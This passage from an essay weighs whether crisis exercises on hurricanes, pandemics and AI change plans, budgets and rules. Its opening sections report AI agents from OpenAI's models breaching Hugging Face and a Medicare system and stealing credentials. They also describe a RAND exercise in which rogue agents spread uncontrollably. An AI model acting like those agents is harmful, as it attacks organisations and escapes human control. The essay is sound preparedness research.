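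Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. Waiting can prevent false alarms, but an agency may spend only a day checking a false alarm, while one that isn't told about a real hack remains exposed. Kwon now thinks it is better to share partial information early. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

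Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would support. A reporting deadline for companies would have dealt with the longest delays in this case, but not with the nine days the news took to travel through the government. So the rules should also name one office to receive reports and set a deadline for passing them on.

### How the incidents compare with the exercises of 2025

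RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had officials respond to an attack by rogue AI agents. One difficulty its players faced was working out who was behind the attack, and the same problem arose in a real incident about a year later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

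The second was dependence on the developer. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model. The two companies linked the events to OpenAI's agents only when OpenAI found stolen passwords and other credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them. In the Medicare case, the victim depended on OpenAI even to learn of the breach.

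Smith and colleagues report that their players prioritised being able to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly. Hugging Face needed to do this too. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial models unexpectedly failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers, so it used an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers. A government could check now whether the AI its security staff rely on would help them in an emergency.

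Much of the exercise did not come true:

| In the exercise | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Machines kill 26 people | No reported deaths or physical damage |
| The right response depends on who attacked | Hugging Face could close the flaws and replace stolen credentials without knowing |
| Agents spread worldwide and nobody can stop them | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and OpenAI shut down the tests |
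| Nobody knows the agents' goals | Investigators could read the agents' reasoning |
| Everyone knows at once that there is a crisis | The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks |

RAND's players met as a cabinet because an obvious disaster had already happened. In Australia, the first sign was a technical email to an address for tips from the public. An exercise could instead begin with such an email and test how long the email takes to reach someone who can act on it.

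The two similarities offer some support for RAND's exercises, but the evidence is only suggestive. RAND did not forecast that these difficulties would occur, and its script guaranteed that players would find attribution hard. Players in its 1995 cyber exercises had already raised this problem, so someone could have identified it without playing the 2025 game.

Anyone comparing the exercises with later events can also choose what to compare. RAND ran games on five other scenarios between June 2025 and February 2026, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. With so many scenarios, one will probably resemble the next incident in some way.

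A test of the exercise would have to start before the next incident. RAND's players could list the ten difficulties they most expect, with a probability for each, and security staff who had not played could do the same. After each serious breach, someone who didn't know who wrote which list could score both against what happened. If the players' list did no better over several incidents, the exercise would have added little to what security staff already expected.

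## Whether exercises change plans, budgets and rules

Even if players correctly name the difficulties of the next AI incident, somebody still has to fix them before it happens. Suppose an exercise at the benefits agency reveals the problem of the duty manager's out-of-date screen. The lesson then has to pass through five steps:

1. Observation: a note-taker records that the old figures led her to let the false claims through.
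2. Recommendation: the after-action report, the written record of what the exercise showed and what should follow, says that the screen should show payments live.
3. Owner: the agency gives the job to its head of technology, with a deadline.
4. Money: the finance director pays for the work.
5. Retest: the agency repeats the exercise to see whether the manager now stops the payments.

The people who run an exercise usually control only the first two steps. The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from hurricanes and pandemics, because official inquiries have reviewed the records.

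### A hurricane plan without buses

In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state and local bodies spent a week planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina, shows that the planners had expected stranded residents, overwhelmed local responders and hospitals with failing generators. They were right about the kinds of trouble, but their estimate of 67,000 deaths was more than 30 times too high.

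Louisiana first asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no reply. When the money came in 2004, the planners had about six weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan rather than to test a finished one. FEMA thought their proposal was too expensive, and the planners dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses said that other plans already covered evacuation. Senator Susan Collins blamed the budget cuts, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

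A follow-up session planned for September 2004 fell through because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1 per cent of what it eventually committed to the project. Louisiana could have paid this itself. At a session on transport in late July 2005, participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10 per cent complete. Under their timeline, 600 buses and 1,200 drivers had to be ready 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. The contractor delivered the draft transport plan two days before Katrina, when the buses should already have been waiting. Everyone at the session had known that the city needed buses, but no level of government had taken responsibility for arranging them.

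The exercise still did some good. Rescuers used a method from the Pam workshops. One group was to take people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground, and another was to move them on to medical centres. The first step saved thousands of people, but the second often failed for lack of vehicles, which left some people without food or water for days.

PBS (2006) reports that only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were about hurricanes, because the Department of Homeland Security was concentrating on terrorism.

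### The right disease and the right scale, in separate exercises

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, describes Exercise Alice, which tested the response to MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, in February 2016. Players discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could use on a larger scale, writing a paper on South Korea, and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Some were partly done, but nobody finished the paper or the plan for quarantine.

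Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people and an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. This lesson did get an owner:

| Date | What happened after Cygnus |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A ministerial committee discusses pandemic flu and asks for work on more radical ways to control transmission, but does not mention the exercise's main conclusion |
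| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| April 2017 | The board's work plan leaves out the more radical measures |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the health department has committed too few resources |
| April 2018 | Ministers report progress, but the work is a year behind schedule |
| November 2018 – November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, about a week before Britain confirms its first Covid-19 cases |

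The ministerial committee did not meet after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. So putting someone in charge of a problem without giving them staff or money may be worse than putting nobody in charge, because ministers can believe that somebody is dealing with it.

Acting fully on Cygnus would have helped, since hospitals and care homes need spare capacity in any pandemic, but it would not have given Britain a way to contain Covid-19. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, so players never practised stopping the early spread. Alice simulated a coronavirus outbreak, but one that reached only 50 cases. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had looked at the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. No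 British exercise before 2020 practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

The inquiry's 2026 report on testing describes the result. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain had no system of widespread testing for several months. South Korea had built a network of public and private laboratories after its MERS outbreak and could increase testing quickly. It is probably easier to persuade a finance ministry to fund preparations after a deadly outbreak than after an exercise.

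Many of the people who needed to act on the lessons never saw them. Only 8 of 42 local emergency forums took part in Cygnus, and the body that represents English councils first heard of Alice through the inquiry, in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said local plans would have been different if councils had known how important quarantine might be.

### A warning four months before the pandemic

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held the main part of Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises. The disease was H7N9, a strain of influenza, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019), which took part in the series. In the scenario, tourists carried the virus out of China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

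Participants had little time to use what they learned. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019), marked for official use only, is dated October, and American health officials heard of the outbreak in China on 30 December. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reports that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. No government could have rebuilt its supply chains in four months, though it could have settled which agency was in charge. The exercise may have helped some participants personally. Government Technology reports that dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department took part and that many of them then led the state's response to Covid-19, but nobody compared them with officials who hadn't taken part.

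Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the American government as a whole. In *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 74 interagency exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019. The auditors examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and identified more than 500 findings. But the departments did not routinely look at results together to find recurring problems and their causes, so the same weakness could turn up in several exercises and be treated as new each time.

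The reports may also leave out the most useful parts. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, note that these reviews have no standard method and that people worry that being candid could create legal liability. An AI company's lawyers would have the same worry about an exercise in which its staff failed to shut down a dangerous agent.

### Vaccine for an attack that never came

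In Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in June 2001, former senior officials responded to a simulated smallpox attack on the United States. Their 12 million doses of vaccine were far too few. That November the government ordered another 155 million doses to have enough for everyone.

Dark Winter appears to have led to new spending faster than any other exercise discussed here, but it was not the only cause. The government had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the larger order, and they probably did more to release the money. The exercise may have helped officials decide what to spend it on.

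Buying vaccine was easier than using it. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, but only about 40,000 received the vaccine, partly because of its side effects. No smallpox attack has happened since, so nobody can yet say that the warning the government acted on was correct. Before Katrina, the government acted on only part of a largely correct warning. If exercises were judged only by whether their scenarios came true, Pam would count as the greater success.

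### What Britain did next

The Covid inquiry tried to ensure that exercise reports led to action. It recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, it also wanted governments to publish findings within three months and an action plan within six, and to keep all such documents in one online archive.

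The government held Exercise Pegasus on three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025. According to the minister's description, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Using an enterovirus moved planners away from influenza. The first two days covered the disease's emergence and containment, which Cygnus had skipped.

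In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which it says builds on early findings from Pegasus. National Health Executive lists measures including a draft law covering different kinds of pandemic, services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stockpiles of laboratory chemicals. The government announced £1 billion for health protection along with the strategy, so some of the lessons have reached the fourth step.

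It is unclear how much of this came from Pegasus, because Hallett had already told the government in 2024 to keep the basic structure of its testing system ready for use. Pegasus may have settled details or made it harder for ministers to delay. The full report on the exercise is due in winter 2026, more than a year after the October session. The government can argue that the exercise wasn't over, since it planned a final phase on recovery for summer 2026. Another exercise would show whether the new testing services work, but under the inquiry's timetable it could wait until 2028.

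### What AI exercises have changed so far

Very few public documents trace a law, a budget or a response plan to an AI exercise. The clearest example is a playbook on how companies and the government can share information about AI-related security incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in January 2025, within months of the second of its two tabletop exercises with technology companies. But following the playbook is voluntary, and the agency might well have written one without the exercises. Investigators could find out whether anyone consulted the playbook in July 2026, when Hugging Face was trying to work out whose agents had attacked the company.

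The exercises that RAND Europe and its partners ran for German, Dutch and French officials are too recent to judge. Shamir and colleagues published the officials' priorities in July 2026, including reviews of how exposed infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks. Each government could now say who is responsible for each priority and how much it will spend. If none can do so by July 2027, the work has probably stopped at recommendations, as Exercise Alice did.

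RAND and others have run hundreds of AI exercises, so a strong effect on policy should have produced more than one or two public examples by now. Some influence would still go unseen, such as when a government keeps its plans secret or a minister who has played a game asks a better question in a meeting.

There is also little published evidence on what players learn. CSER says that the Intelligence Rising team surveys players before and after each exercise and will publish the results shortly. In 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the evaluation as forthcoming, and neither source gives any results. Even a large change in the answers would be hard to interpret, because one of the game's aims is to make the risks of advanced AI feel more plausible. An increase in players' worry would show that the game had met this aim, but not that the risk is as great as they now think.

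Players' own accounts have the same weakness. Adler, who played the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, wrote that it had changed how he thinks about AI risk. His account is credible, but players whose views didn't change are less likely to write about it. A changed opinion may also be less accurate than the old one.

### Whether a game teaches its designer's opinions

A vivid exercise can make an assumption feel like experience. Dark Winter's script assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others, which some epidemiologists thought was far too high. Players would probably remember the simulated epidemic long after forgetting the assumption behind it.

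Strategy games about AI carry a further risk, because the expectations players form in them can affect what happens in reality. Suppose a minister would sign an agreement to slow AI development only if she thought China was at least 60 per cent likely to keep it. Before a game, she thinks the likelihood is 70 per cent. In the game, a colleague from another department plays China and cheats. She lowers her estimate to 50 per cent, even though she has learned nothing about China. She then refuses a real agreement, and a race like the one in the game begins.

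Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitating Intelligence Rising also greatly increased their own concern about an AI race, particularly one that leads to war. They may have noticed real dangers by watching players think, but they had also helped write the rules that encourage players to race, so part of the change could come from seeing their own assumptions acted out 43 times.

The usual defence is that organisers can vary the scenarios and hold open debriefs. The same facilitators also learned more from the game than to fear a race. They became more willing to accept China reaching advanced AI first, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states, and more convinced that policies must suit many possible futures. An organiser could run one session in which inspectors can detect cheating and another in which they can't, then show players which rules produced each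 ending, so that the minister could see that her 50 per cent depended on a rule.

This defence is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how well it works for AI games. Varying the scenario helps only with the assumptions the organiser varies. If AI advances quickly in every version, players may still leave expecting rapid progress. A debrief lasts perhaps half an hour after several hours of play, and players who have just lost a simulated war may not want to question the game's rules.

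Exercises can also give false reassurance. Hallett found that the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 had given British governments a false sense of security. A cabinet that easily shuts down rogue agents in a game could become overconfident in the same way, especially if the facilitator let every shutdown order succeed.

### A trial that organisers could run

Organisers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would recruit 60 teams from different public bodies and choose 30 at random to play a four-hour game. The other 30 would attend a briefing of the same length, with the same experts and facts. Any difference between the groups would come from playing rather than from the information or the time spent thinking about AI. To make the trial fairer, the briefed teams could play the game a year later.

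All 60 teams would take a test before the exercise, on the day, and six months later, when the excitement had worn off. Some questions should have answers that anyone can check, such as who can order a supplier to hand over its logs and how long the supplier keeps them. The teams would also respond to a short crisis scenario new to both groups, and examiners who didn't know which teams had played would mark the responses.

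The test should include separate questions about opinions, such as how likely China is to keep an agreement. To measure persuasion, organisers could give half of the playing teams rules that reward racing and the other half rules that reward cooperation. If the two halves then give different estimates for the real world, the rules have changed their opinions without providing evidence about it. Repeating the comparison with and without a full debrief would show whether debriefing, the usual defence, works, though it would need more teams.

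Each team would end its session by listing the gaps it found and choosing the most serious one. A year later, auditors would check whether that gap had an owner and a budget, whether anyone had fixed it, and whether a retest had confirmed the fix. They should examine documents and systems rather than rely on the team's account, since Hancock's officials could truthfully have said that they had a board. The auditors would also have to judge how serious the gaps were, because otherwise a team could do well by choosing an easy one.

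If 20 of the 30 playing teams had fixed their gap, compared with 10 of the 30 briefed teams, the game would probably be the reason, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50. If the figures were 15 and 10, chance would produce such a difference about three times in ten, and organisers would need more teams to tell whether the game helped.

Running thirty games is realistic, since the Intelligence Rising team and RAND have each run more than that. Finding 60 willing teams would be harder, and the volunteers would probably be keener than most public bodies, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. The trial would show whether games lead to more repairs than briefings do, but not whether the teams would handle a real attack better. If games don't lead to more repairs, departments could use the cheaper briefing and spend the savings on the repairs.
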